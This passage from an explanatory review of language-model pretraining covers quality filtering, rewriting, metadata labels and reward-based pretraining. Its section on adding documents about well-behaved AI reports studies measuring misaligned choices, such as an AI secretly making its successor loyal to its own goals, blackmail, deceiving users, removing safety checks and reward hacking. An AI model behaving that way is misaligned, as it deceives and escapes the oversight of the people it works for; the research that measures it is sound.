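| 33 trillion | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 240 trillion | 63 | 8 | 1 |

With 4 trillion tokens, the developer can use only a small part of the crawl, so it makes sense to choose the best part. Patel and Han's small models were in this position. With 33 trillion, Fang and colleagues' results favor nine passes over the strictly filtered text for a dense model, but Jha and colleagues' results suggest that a mixture-of-experts model would do better with a looser filter. With 240 trillion, a strict filter would require far more repetition than either study supports, unless the developer adds other text or rewrites poor pages instead of dropping them.

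Model size matters as well as the number of passes over the data, because a small model can't benefit from poor text however long it trains. Too strict a filter can also do harm even when repetition isn't the problem. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* reported in 2021 that aggressive filtering lowered a model's performance on a wide range of tasks. The suggested explanation is that the filter's score only approximates quality, so selecting too strongly for a high score eventually makes the chosen text worse.

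### What prediction loss can't show about truth

The case against filtering relies mainly on prediction loss, which can fall when a model copies a myth. Even when a false belief raises the loss, it barely changes the average. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token article reveals whether the writer believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If the probability a model assigns to the true answer falls from 0.99 to 0.25, the average loss per token on an article that gets it right rises by only 0.0014 nats.

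Mohri and colleagues also tested their models on three sets of easy questions about everyday physics, school science and social situations. The results were noisy but showed roughly the same trends as the loss. These questions aren't designed to test for popular misconceptions, so the results don't settle the matter either.

A formula from the same paper shows when filtering would make a model more truthful. It assumes a simplified model whose answers match the proportions in the relevant training text. Let $p$ be the share of that text that gives the right answer, $k_T$ the fraction of the right text that the filter keeps, and $k_F$ the fraction of the wrong text that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the right answer by

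$$-\ln\left(p + (1-p)\frac{k_F}{k_T}\right).$$

For the Great Wall myth, where one page in four was right, three imaginary filters would have these effects:

| True pages kept | False pages kept | Probability of the truth afterward | Loss on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.47 lower |
| 10% | 10% | 0.25 | Unchanged |
| 5% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.56 higher |

Only the ratio of $k_F$ to $k_T$ matters, so a very strict filter doesn't help unless it removes false pages at a higher rate than true ones. Gururangan and colleagues' comparison of news outlets suggests that the GPT-3 filter roughly matched the second row. A filter that favors polished writing could match the third row on subjects where the false pages are better written.

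The formula also implies that filtering helps little when most pages are already right. Mohri and colleagues think this is the usual case. They searched the crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5-mini classify them. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Results in the other three subjects were similar or better. But these questions had rare, specialized keywords, and more pages may well repeat a popular myth than contradict it.

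Such a myth may fall under the exception that Mohri and colleagues make for false text that looks exactly like good text. They expect a model trained on enough pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France to learn the wrong capital. The first-token result shows why a larger model wouldn't necessarily avoid this mistake. A model can set scrambled pages aside because it recognizes them after a few words, but nothing in a well-written false page may mark it as false.

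Filters that judge text by its appearance can also miss defects. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a test of standard cleaning rules on deliberately defective text. The rules let some of it through, and the share of defective documents was not clearly lower after filtering than before.

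## Can rewriting, labelling or adding text fix what copying teaches?

Developers can fix some of what copying teaches by improving the text a model copies, without discarding pages as a filter does. They can have another model rewrite the pages, label each page so that the model can tell good text from bad, or add documents written for the purpose. Rewriting lets developers get more training out of scarce text, and labels can separate reliable pages from unreliable ones if the labels are accurate. Documents about well-behaved AI change a model's answers to similar questions, but the evidence is mixed on whether they change its behavior elsewhere.

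### Rewriting pages when text is scarce

In early work, Microsoft trained phi-1.5 (2023) on textbook-style text generated by a language model, while *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) used a model to paraphrase existing pages. Much of the work since then has tried to keep rewrites close to their source. Some systems allow only deletions and small repairs, and others train the rewriter with a reward for staying faithful to the page.

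In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) combined two kinds of rewriting. Rephrasing changes the wording and removes unwanted material such as stray navigation text. Reformatting turns a page into something like an exercise, so a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method becomes a question and answer about where the method came from. They trained a 1-billion-parameter rewriter using rewards for quality, faithfulness and usefulness to the main model at its current stage. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter and added a new batch of its output to the training set.

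The main models had only a tenth of the text that normally suits their size. The table gives their average scores on nine tests of common sense, language and science. The last column gives the scores after the same amount of training on human text that was never repeated.

| Parameters | Human text available | Repeating it | Adding rewrites | Unlimited human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
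| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

Yu and Xiong estimate that matching the scores in the fourth column would take 3.4 to 5.2 times as much new human text as matching the scores from repetition.

The two larger models did better with rewrites than with unlimited human text, but not on every test. With rewrites, the largest model scored higher on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions (47.3% against 41.7%), but lower on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the right continuation of a passage (53.9% against 56.5%). The rewrites may therefore have helped partly by giving the models practice with questions and answers. The rewriter had also been trained on far more text than these models, so it may have added some of its own knowledge to the rewrites.

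### What the rewriter passes on

An untrained rewriter passes on many errors. When Yu and Xiong asked one to reformat 1,000 pages, only 34.8% of the results were faithful to the source, and 57.0% contained a wrong or unsupported answer. Training with all the rewards raised the faithful share to 96.1%, but the same judge supplied the reward and measured the result, which probably inflates the figure. A separate check showed a smaller gain, with the share of rewrites that kept more than 80% of the names on the page rising from 62% to 76%.

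The faithfulness reward also made the text more useful. The rewrites for the smallest model were worth 5.2 times as much as repetition with the reward, but only 2.1 times as much without it.

The rewriter's style carries over too. Text from the untrained rewriter was more predictable than human text and lacked the unusual passages found in human writing. Training the rewriter reduced this difference but didn't remove it. Such narrowing is one of the signs of model collapse.

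Even a perfectly faithful rewriter would leave popular myths in place. If a page claims that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a faithful version must repeat the claim. A rewriter allowed to depart from its source could correct the myth, but it could also invent things. Rewriting can also give carelessly written pages the polish of careful ones, so that a model could no longer use style to guess which pages are reliable. This would help where writers had faked a careful style, but it would do harm where style was still informative.

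### How a label separates two kinds of text

Conditional training labels text by quality instead of removing the bad part. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested a version in which a program scores every sentence and puts a "good" marker before those above a cut-off and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model trains on all the text with the next-token loss. After training, each prompt begins with the "good" marker.

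Suppose that 1,000 pages discuss the Great Wall and 250 of them deny the myth, the same proportion as before. Labels based on each site's record of accuracy might divide them like this:

| Label | Pages denying the myth | Pages repeating it | Probability of the truth after this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 180 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Bad | 70 | 730 | 0.09 |
| No labels used | 250 | 750 | 0.25 |

A filter that kept only the 200 good pages would also raise the probability to 0.90. Labeling also lets the model learn from the other 800 pages, which may contain useful facts about Chinese history. But a filter or label based on polish instead of accuracy might leave the probability at 0.25.

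Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They tested whether the models could avoid offensive language, avoid personal information such as email addresses, and follow a style guide for Python code. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with labels. Filtering also worked well, but on two of the three goals it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried.

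Labels worked better when they were used from the start. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half.

The same automatic scorers produced the labels and graded the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a scorer's standard, whatever that standard is. None of the three goals involved truth. The labels also gave only partial protection against hostile prompts. The output kept getting worse as another model searched for more hostile prompts over ten rounds, although models trained with labels generally did much better than those trained without them.

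### Using the source as a label

A page's web address is an easier label to obtain because crawlers already record it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of pages about Tim Cook of Apple, which range from biographies to jokes that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". They put the site's name at the top of each document for the first 90% of training, but didn't train the model to predict the name. The last 10% used documents without site names, so that the model would also work without them.

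A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same number of tokens, and needed 240 billion to match the first model. Without the unlabeled final stage, the average fell to 50.3% when the tests supplied no address.

Users could also steer the model by starting the prompt with a web address. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

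Replacing every site name with a random string left the average score unchanged, so the benefit in training came from marking which pages were from the same site. A random string doesn't show that one site is more careful than another, so the model would have to learn that from the pages.

The evidence that labeling makes a model more truthful is weak. The labeled model scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary one, but training the ordinary model on 50% more text raised its score to 37.8%. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

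### When labels fail

A label can give a model information it would otherwise have to infer from the text. If every document about medicine is labelled "medicine", the model has less need to recognize the subject from the first few words, and may do badly when the label is missing.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial languages. Each text followed one of 32 possible grammars, determined by five two-way choices, and the labels recorded those choices. The models trained with labels saw them on only half of their training texts. The researchers then gave each model the start of a text, without a label, and measured how often the model continued it grammatically.

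| Labels in training | Prompt of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Three of the five choices | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All five choices | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The model trained on fully labeled text could not identify the grammar from five tokens, although the model trained without labels usually could. The labels improved next-token prediction only when they were also present at test time. The failure on short text matters for chatbots because people often ask short questions with few clues about the kind of source the answer should come from. A developer can avoid the problem by adding a label to every prompt.

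Tests on web text have found similar limits. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found that adding web addresses to the training text sped up training, but that adding quality scores or labels for topic or format gave no clear benefit. The addresses improved test scores only when the prompts were fairly long. The topic and format labels did help steer what the model wrote.

This partly conflicts with Gao and colleagues, who found that short topic descriptions such as "technology leader biography" worked about as well as addresses. The level of detail may explain some of the difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that models trained with finer-grained labels represented a document's topic better, and that full addresses helped more than site names alone. The models also gave a lot of attention to the opening characters that nearly all addresses share, which carry no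 information about the page. It is still unclear how address labels help.

A warning written in ordinary sentences may not work as a label. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from *Negation Neglect* that models learn imperfectly from documents containing negations, so a model might learn a myth even from pages that debunk it. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one reader asked whether a model might learn a false event from a novel as fact if no page explicitly denied it.

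### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Much of the web's text about AI describes systems that deceive people or seize power. A chatbot is a model that continues text in the role of an AI assistant, so it might copy the behaviour described. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

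The researchers compared four training sets. One was ordinary web text. Another left out most discussion of AI by replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents an AI faced a high-stakes choice, and it behaved well in one set and badly in the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. The added documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 questions based on a textbook.

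The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer, before and after post-training on demonstrations and on pairs of better and worse responses. Each prompt described the model as an AI.

| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
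| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Most of the benefit remained after post-training, and it extended to the textbook questions. However, adding the examples lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

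The bad examples made the base model slightly worse on the article questions, but after post-training it chose the misaligned answer less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing plenty of bad behavior early on may make a model easier to train out of it. When the bad examples appeared only in the last billion tokens of base training, the harm was larger and lasted, with the model choosing the misaligned answer about 74% of the time before post-training and 48% after.

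The size of the benefit depends on the model used for comparison. OLMo 3, an open model of similar size, was trained without the added documents and chose the misaligned answer to 14% of the article questions under the same prompt. Its developers used more training text and longer post-training. The documents may therefore make up for weak post-training more than they improve on strong post-training.

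The documents' resemblance to the test also seems to have mattered, since stories with admirable AI characters were much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The added text failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general.

### How far does the effect reach?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tried the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics and code, but no safety training.

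| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the documents came in | Throughout base training, or only near the end | After pretraining |
| Later training | Demonstrations and response pairs, including safety data | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning, without safety data |
| Result on the two-choice questions | Large benefit from good examples | Smaller benefit from good examples |
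| Result in chats and agent tasks | Not tested | No consistent difference between good and bad examples |

In both studies, good examples improved answers to Tice and colleagues' questions, and some of the improvement survived later training. Bad examples that came late in training made these answers worse. The copies in OpenAI's experiment gave far fewer misaligned answers overall, which left less room for improvement.

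The studies differ in how widely they tested the effect. OpenAI also ran seven chat tests, on topics such as deceiving users, blackmail and removing safety checks. The copy of the model trained on examples of good AI behaviour and the copy trained on bad examples scored similarly on five. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy trained without added documents, so training on documents about AI safety may have helped whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. In agent tasks, which included impossible coding problems that can lead a model to cheat, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

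OpenAI's results therefore don't contradict Tice and colleagues' measurements, but they weaken the broader claim that such documents make a model better behaved. We can't tell whether reinforcement learning removed the effect or whether the effect wouldn't have shown up in these tests anyway, because Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for agent tasks.

Timing might also matter. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about a set of values improved a model's choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when it was included from the start of pretraining, but not when it was added only at midtraining. But Baines and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which later training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behavior in unfamiliar agent tasks, and the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

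Baines and colleagues' own experiments show how easily later training can override the documents. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who assign shipping crews according to a charter of fairness rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter favored was also the cheapest. When the charter and cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

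In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The model trained on documents about the charter followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on those documents. So documents can teach behavior that the later examples leave out, but not reliably.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap between words and behavior. They added documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to keep models that later learned to hack from becoming misaligned in other ways. The models described reward hacking more favorably but still became broadly misaligned after learning it. Such documents could create new associations but were less effective at overriding existing ones.

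### Which failures of copying can these methods reach?

Labels are the most promising method for errors that many pages share, as long as they reflect accuracy and accompany the prompt. Adding correct pages also works in principle, but it takes many of them. If three pages in four repeat the Great Wall myth, raising the share of correct pages to 90% requires adding 26 correct pages for every four old ones. Developers would also have to know which claims are false, and a model that could tell the new pages from the old might still repeat the myth in casual contexts.

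Some writers fake signs of quality, such as a careful tone. Rewriting every page in one style removes these cues. A source label can provide a better one, since a careful site's address is harder to imitate than its tone.

None of the three methods recovers what the writer knew but didn't write down. Labelling a page with a museum's web address, for example, doesn't reveal what is in the museum's catalogue. Adding documents in which an AI admits ignorance might make a model more likely to hedge, but none of these experiments tested that.

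Rewriting can help a model remember a rare fact, such as a birthday that appears on only one page, but it doesn't help with birthdays that appear nowhere. It also makes the singleton rate misleading, because ten paraphrases of one page look like ten mentions.

But rewriting can fix a shortcut that more text of the same kind would not, as reversing the training answers did for the star graph.

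## Can rewards replace the next-token loss on ordinary text?

Rewards can add to what a model learns from ordinary text, but they haven't replaced the next-token loss. Researchers have mostly used them in a short extra stage after next-token pretraining. In the usual design, the model writes a chain of thought, predicts what comes next on a page, and gets a reward if the prediction fits the actual text. Nobody has to write an answer key, but if the page contains errors, the model is rewarded for predicting them. In another design, an already trained model judges the predictions, so the results depend on how well it judges.

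### The reward inside the next-token loss

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that the next-token loss is already equivalent to a reward. Let $a$ be a token that the model picks and $x$ the token on the page. If the training program treats the probability in the formula as a fixed number, this reward changes the parameters in the same way, on average, as the next-token loss:

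$$r(a) = \begin{cases} 1/p_\theta(x) & \text{if } a = x, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.01 rarely picks it, but gets a reward of 100 when it does. With a flat reward of 1, the average adjustment would be only 1% as large, so the model would learn little from correct tokens to which it assigns low probability.

A flat reward also favors a different model. In the Canberra and Sydney example, the next-token loss favored a model that copied the pages' 70% and 30%. With a flat reward for matching the page, the expected reward is

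$$0.7\,p_\theta(\text{Canberra}) + 0.3\,p_\theta(\text{Sydney}),$$

which is highest when the model always answers Canberra. A flat reward therefore removes errors that only a minority of pages make, but turns a majority's error into a certainty.

Wu and colleagues tested other versions of this reward by pretraining models with up to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The models predicted each token without reasoning first. Some versions of the reward made the models more confident in their predictions, and others made them less so. The more confident models did better in later reinforcement learning on mathematics, although more varied guesses might seem to give a model more to explore.

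### Reasoning before each guess

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, used a flat reward but let the model reason before predicting. The model reads the beginning of a text, writes a chain of thought, and then gives a prediction $y$ that is $l$ bytes long. With $x_{\ge t}$ for the real continuation and $B$ for the positions where its tokens end, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = x_{\ge t}[1{:}l] \text{ and } l \in B, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

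Suppose the text begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues "size and decreases with distance squared". The predictions "size" and "size and" both get a reward of 1. The prediction "siz" gets 0 because it stops partway through a token, and so does "magnitude", even though it means the same as "size".

The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. Most tokens are easy to predict without reasoning, so they used a smaller model to select the positions where its predictions were uncertain. The main model generated eight responses at each of these positions.

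The table shows how often the model predicted the next token correctly in 200 other problems. A token's difficulty depends on how unsure the model was about it before this training.

| How the model predicted | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, before this training | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| With reasoning, before this training | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| With reasoning, after this training | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

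Reasoning at first made the predictions much worse, probably because the model had learned to solve problems rather than continue someone else's text. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 19.2% to 7.4% on hard tokens. The fair measure of the first model's progress is therefore its rise from 20.4% to 23.8%, which brought its average accuracy level with that of a 32-billion-parameter model that predicted directly.

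Some of the model's reasoning is about the writer more than the subject. In one example, a passage about the length of vectors breaks off after "we can go over some". The model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as possible next words, and describes what usually follows a formula in educational materials. This is a sensible way to match the original text, but it teaches the model nothing about vectors.

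It is hard to tell how useful this training is for other tasks. Dong and colleagues tested the model on 200 difficult questions with checkable answers, and its score rose from 51.2% to 56.3%. With so few questions, chance could easily shift a score by three or four points. They also trained a copy of the starting model on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss. Its score fell to 10.7%, and further reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0%. The solutions in the training text contain no long chains of thought, so this copy probably learned to stop writing them, and beating a model damaged in this way isn't good evidence for the reward. The experiment also doesn't show whether the method works on text other than mathematics, or on a model that hasn't already learned to reason.

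### Rewarding a thought for how much it helps

An exact-match reward treats a near miss the same as a wild guess. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead reward a thought for how much it raises the log probability of the token that actually came next. With $c$ for the thought and $x$ for that token,

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $\bar p$ is the prediction a second copy of the model makes without using a thought. The copy's parameters are an average of the main model's recent ones. If the copy never changed, the main model could earn rewards just by getting better at predicting without a thought. If the copy followed the main model too closely, the rewards would shrink toward zero.

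The expected reward equals the fall in prediction loss. To see this, keep the context and the thought fixed, and average over the tokens that could come next in the training text. The model writes its thought before seeing the next token, so the thought is the same for all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{text}}}[r(c)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \bar p(x \mid x_{<t})\right]}_{\text{loss without the thought}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(x \mid x_{<t}, c)\right]}_{\text{loss with the thought}}.$$

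Take the text "A train covers 120 km in 1.5 hours, so its average speed in km/h is". Suppose 90% of pages with this text continue with the correct answer, 80, and 10% with an incorrect one, 75. In its thought, the model divides 120 by 1.5.

| Next token | Share of pages | Probability without the thought | Probability with the thought | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
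| 75 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |

The expected reward is $0.9 \times 1.04 - 0.1 \times 1.39 = 0.80$. This equals the drop in expected loss, from 1.245 to 0.446.

Each of the two losses is the entropy of the text plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in the earlier decomposition. The entropy cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[r(c)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, \bar p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)).$$

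The expected reward is highest when the second divergence is zero, meaning that the model's predictions after the thought match the distribution of the text exactly. RLP therefore has the same target as the next-token loss, and the ideal model would still give the mistaken 75 a probability of 10%.

The reward also discourages risky thoughts, which could either raise or lower the right token's probability by a lot. Suppose half of a model's thoughts raise that probability to 0.9 and the other half lower it to 0.1. The average probability is 0.5, but the average log probability is −1.20, the same as for a steady probability of 0.30.

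Writing a long thought before every token would take far too much computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document. For each chosen token, the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens, and training made the better-than-average ones more probable. Training with this limit raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average test score from 34.0% to 42.2%, while training with a limit of 512 tokens reduced it from 34.0% to 24.7%.

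### Results before and after post-training

The main experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science tests. Post-training was fine-tuning on worked solutions, then reinforcement learning with checked answers.

| Model and extra training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
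| 1.7 billion, none | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| 1.7 billion, next-token loss | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| 1.7 billion, RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| 12 billion, next-token loss | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| 12 billion, RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

Both 12-billion-parameter models came from the same pretraining run. One continued with the next-token loss until it had seen 20 trillion tokens. The other stopped at 19.8 trillion, then trained on 250 million tokens with RLP.

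RLP's lead at this size shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after post-training. The ordinary model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, jumped from 24.2% to 61.8% during post-training, so it probably had much of the knowledge beforehand but didn't reason its way to an answer. RLP seems to have taught the model to do this earlier. On science questions, the RLP model was ahead after post-training when each model gave its most probable answer, but slightly behind (64.8% against 66.9%) when the researchers averaged scores over four sampled answers.

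### Does the advantage survive a fair comparison?

RLP uses much more computation per document than ordinary training because the model has to write its thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues therefore used about 35 times as much text for ordinary training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.4% after RLP on 170 million tokens of a reasoning dataset, compared with 38.0% after ordinary training on 6 billion tokens from the same dataset and 34.2% with no extra training.

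This comparison counts a generated token as using as much compute as a training token, although generating one takes only about a third of the arithmetic, so if anything it overstates RLP's compute. But it may be unfair to ordinary training because both methods used the same maximum learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. That rate is normal for reinforcement learning but low for next-token training. Li and colleagues used one 20 times higher to fine-tune their models on instructions.

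RLP also worked on academic papers, textbooks and web data, with averages between 41.6% and 42.1%. But the paper describes the web data as question-and-answer pairs from Common Crawl, so this isn't a test on raw web pages.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with Dong and colleagues' exact-match reward. When both methods rewarded the same number of tokens, the small model averaged 42.9% with RLP and 35.7% with exact matching. Unlike the model Dong and colleagues used, this one had not already learned to reason.

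Tang and colleagues provide a more independent test. They used looped models, which can run the same layers up to four times before predicting a token and don't write out a thought. The reward for stopping after $k$ loops is

$$R(k) = \log p_\theta^{(k)}(x) - \log \bar p(x) - \lambda(k - k_0),$$

where $\bar p$ again comes from an averaged copy of the model, $k_0$ is the number of loops that copy would use, and $\lambda$ sets the charge for extra loops. The researchers compared this method with two others, using the same starting models, mathematics text and number of training steps.

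| Extra training | Hard tokens, 1.4 billion | MATH-500, 1.4 billion | Hard tokens, 2.6 billion | MATH-500, 2.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 20.6% | 34.4% | 43.0% |
| Next-token loss | 34.3% | 29.4% | 35.2% | 43.2% |
| Reward for the output only | 33.0% | 12.6% | 33.0% | 18.0% |
| LoopRPT | 34.8% | 37.0% | 37.2% | 43.5% |

LoopRPT beat ordinary training in every comparison, but its lead on hard tokens was only 0.5 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it led by 7.6 points for the smaller model and just 0.3 for the larger. Rewarding only the final output made both models much worse, so the benefit depends on which reward is used.

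LoopRPT also trains with a version of the next-token loss that gives more weight to loops with higher rewards. When Tang and colleagues removed this loss and a term that keeps the number of loops varied, the smaller model's accuracy on hard tokens fell to 33.8%, about the same as with no extra training.

### Matching meaning instead of exact words

Li and colleagues trained models to predict a whole sentence, using either the text before it or the text on both sides. A second model gave a reward of 1 if the prediction meant the same as the real text, and 0 otherwise. At first the prediction had to match a single sentence, which worked poorly because some sentences held one formula and others a complete solution, and the predictions often covered several sentences. The researchers then accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of the real continuation. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's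 score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.7% to 64.8%, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 20.6% to 27.2%. After further training with checked answers, the lead on the AIME shrank to 2.3 points. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same text with the next-token loss, so the text itself may account for some of the gain.

Rewarding similar meaning doesn't always work better than rewarding exact matches. In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026), a small model that kept training at test time averaged 18.0 on 12 long-document tasks with exact-match rewards and 17.5 with rewards for similar meaning.

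Concept-level prediction accepts synonyms without using rewards or reasoning. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, replaced the loss on nouns, verbs and adjectives with

$$L = -\log \sum_{t \in T} p_\theta(t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $T$ contains the original word and its synonyms in that context. Suppose a model continues "this sticker can be" with "placed" at 0.20, "attached" at 0.15 and "put" at 0.10. If the page has "placed", the ordinary loss is 1.61, but the concept loss is only 0.80. The researchers fine-tuned nine existing models on about 2 million tokens each. The models' internal representations then matched people's judgments of sentence similarity better than after ordinary training on the same text, or after training with random words in place of synonyms. They also did better on science questions, but not on questions about everyday situations.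 Overall perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss, was one or two points worse than after ordinary training. These were small experiments on passages of at most 256 tokens, so they don't show what the method would do in pretraining.

### When the page is wrong

All of these methods score the model by how well its predictions match the page. This can improve its reasoning, because working out the train's speed is a good way to predict a page that gives the right speed. The model could also trace the path through a star graph in its thoughts before predicting the first number, though none of these studies tested that. But if the page repeats a popular myth, the model scores best by predicting the myth, however well it reasons.

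Suppose again that three in four pages claim the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. With an exact-match reward, repeating the myth earns 0.75 on average and denying it earns 0.25, so the best strategy is to repeat it every time. A reward for matching the meaning of a sentence has the same effect. Now suppose a model trained with RLP already copies the proportions in the text, and a thought about the wall's width leads it to give the truth a probability of 0.99. The expected loss rises from 0.56 to 3.46, so the expected reward for the thought is −2.9.

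Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the actual next token in the text the ground truth, and argue that rewarding that token therefore rewards accuracy. The argument is reasonable for edited mathematics solutions, but not for the web as a whole.

The exact-match reward also encourages bluffing about things that only the writer knew. In the museum example, where the model gave 1887 a 40% chance, guessing that year earns 0.40 on average. Writing "probably painted in 1887" earns nothing, because the label doesn't contain "probably".

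### Replacing the page with a judge

A training program needs some other source of information to reject a false page. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that has already finished training. Its method, Self-Improving Pretraining, splits each document into a beginning and the next 128 tokens. The finished model can rewrite those 128 tokens. It also scores several possible continuations, which can include the original text, the rewrite and attempts by the model being trained. In most of the experiments, training raised the probability of the highest-scoring continuation relative to the lowest-scoring one.

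The beginning of the document stays as it was, even if it is offensive or badly written. The new model can therefore learn to recover from a bad start, which it couldn't do if developers had filtered out the document or rewritten all of it.

Tan and colleagues continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model, with separate runs for quality, factual accuracy and safety. They measured quality as the share of comparisons in which the further-trained model's text beat the starting model's.

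| Goal | Starting model | More next-token training | Trained with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

In the quality and factual accuracy runs, GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, both supplied the rewards and graded most of the tests, so the gains on those tests are probably inflated. Scores also rose on tests with fixed answers. In one run, the score on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 22.4% to 27.7%, and the average on eight general tests rose from 47.6% to about 50.5%. In the safety run, a smaller, specially trained model supplied the rewards, so the grader was at least a different model.

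The judge mattered more than the rewrites in these runs. The safety result in the table came from comparing the original text with 16 attempts by the new model, and adding a rewrite to the candidates slightly lowered the score. Without a judge, a model trained on its own attempts got a nearly perfect safety score of 99.5, but only because it wrote harmless nonsense, which scored 2.0 for quality.

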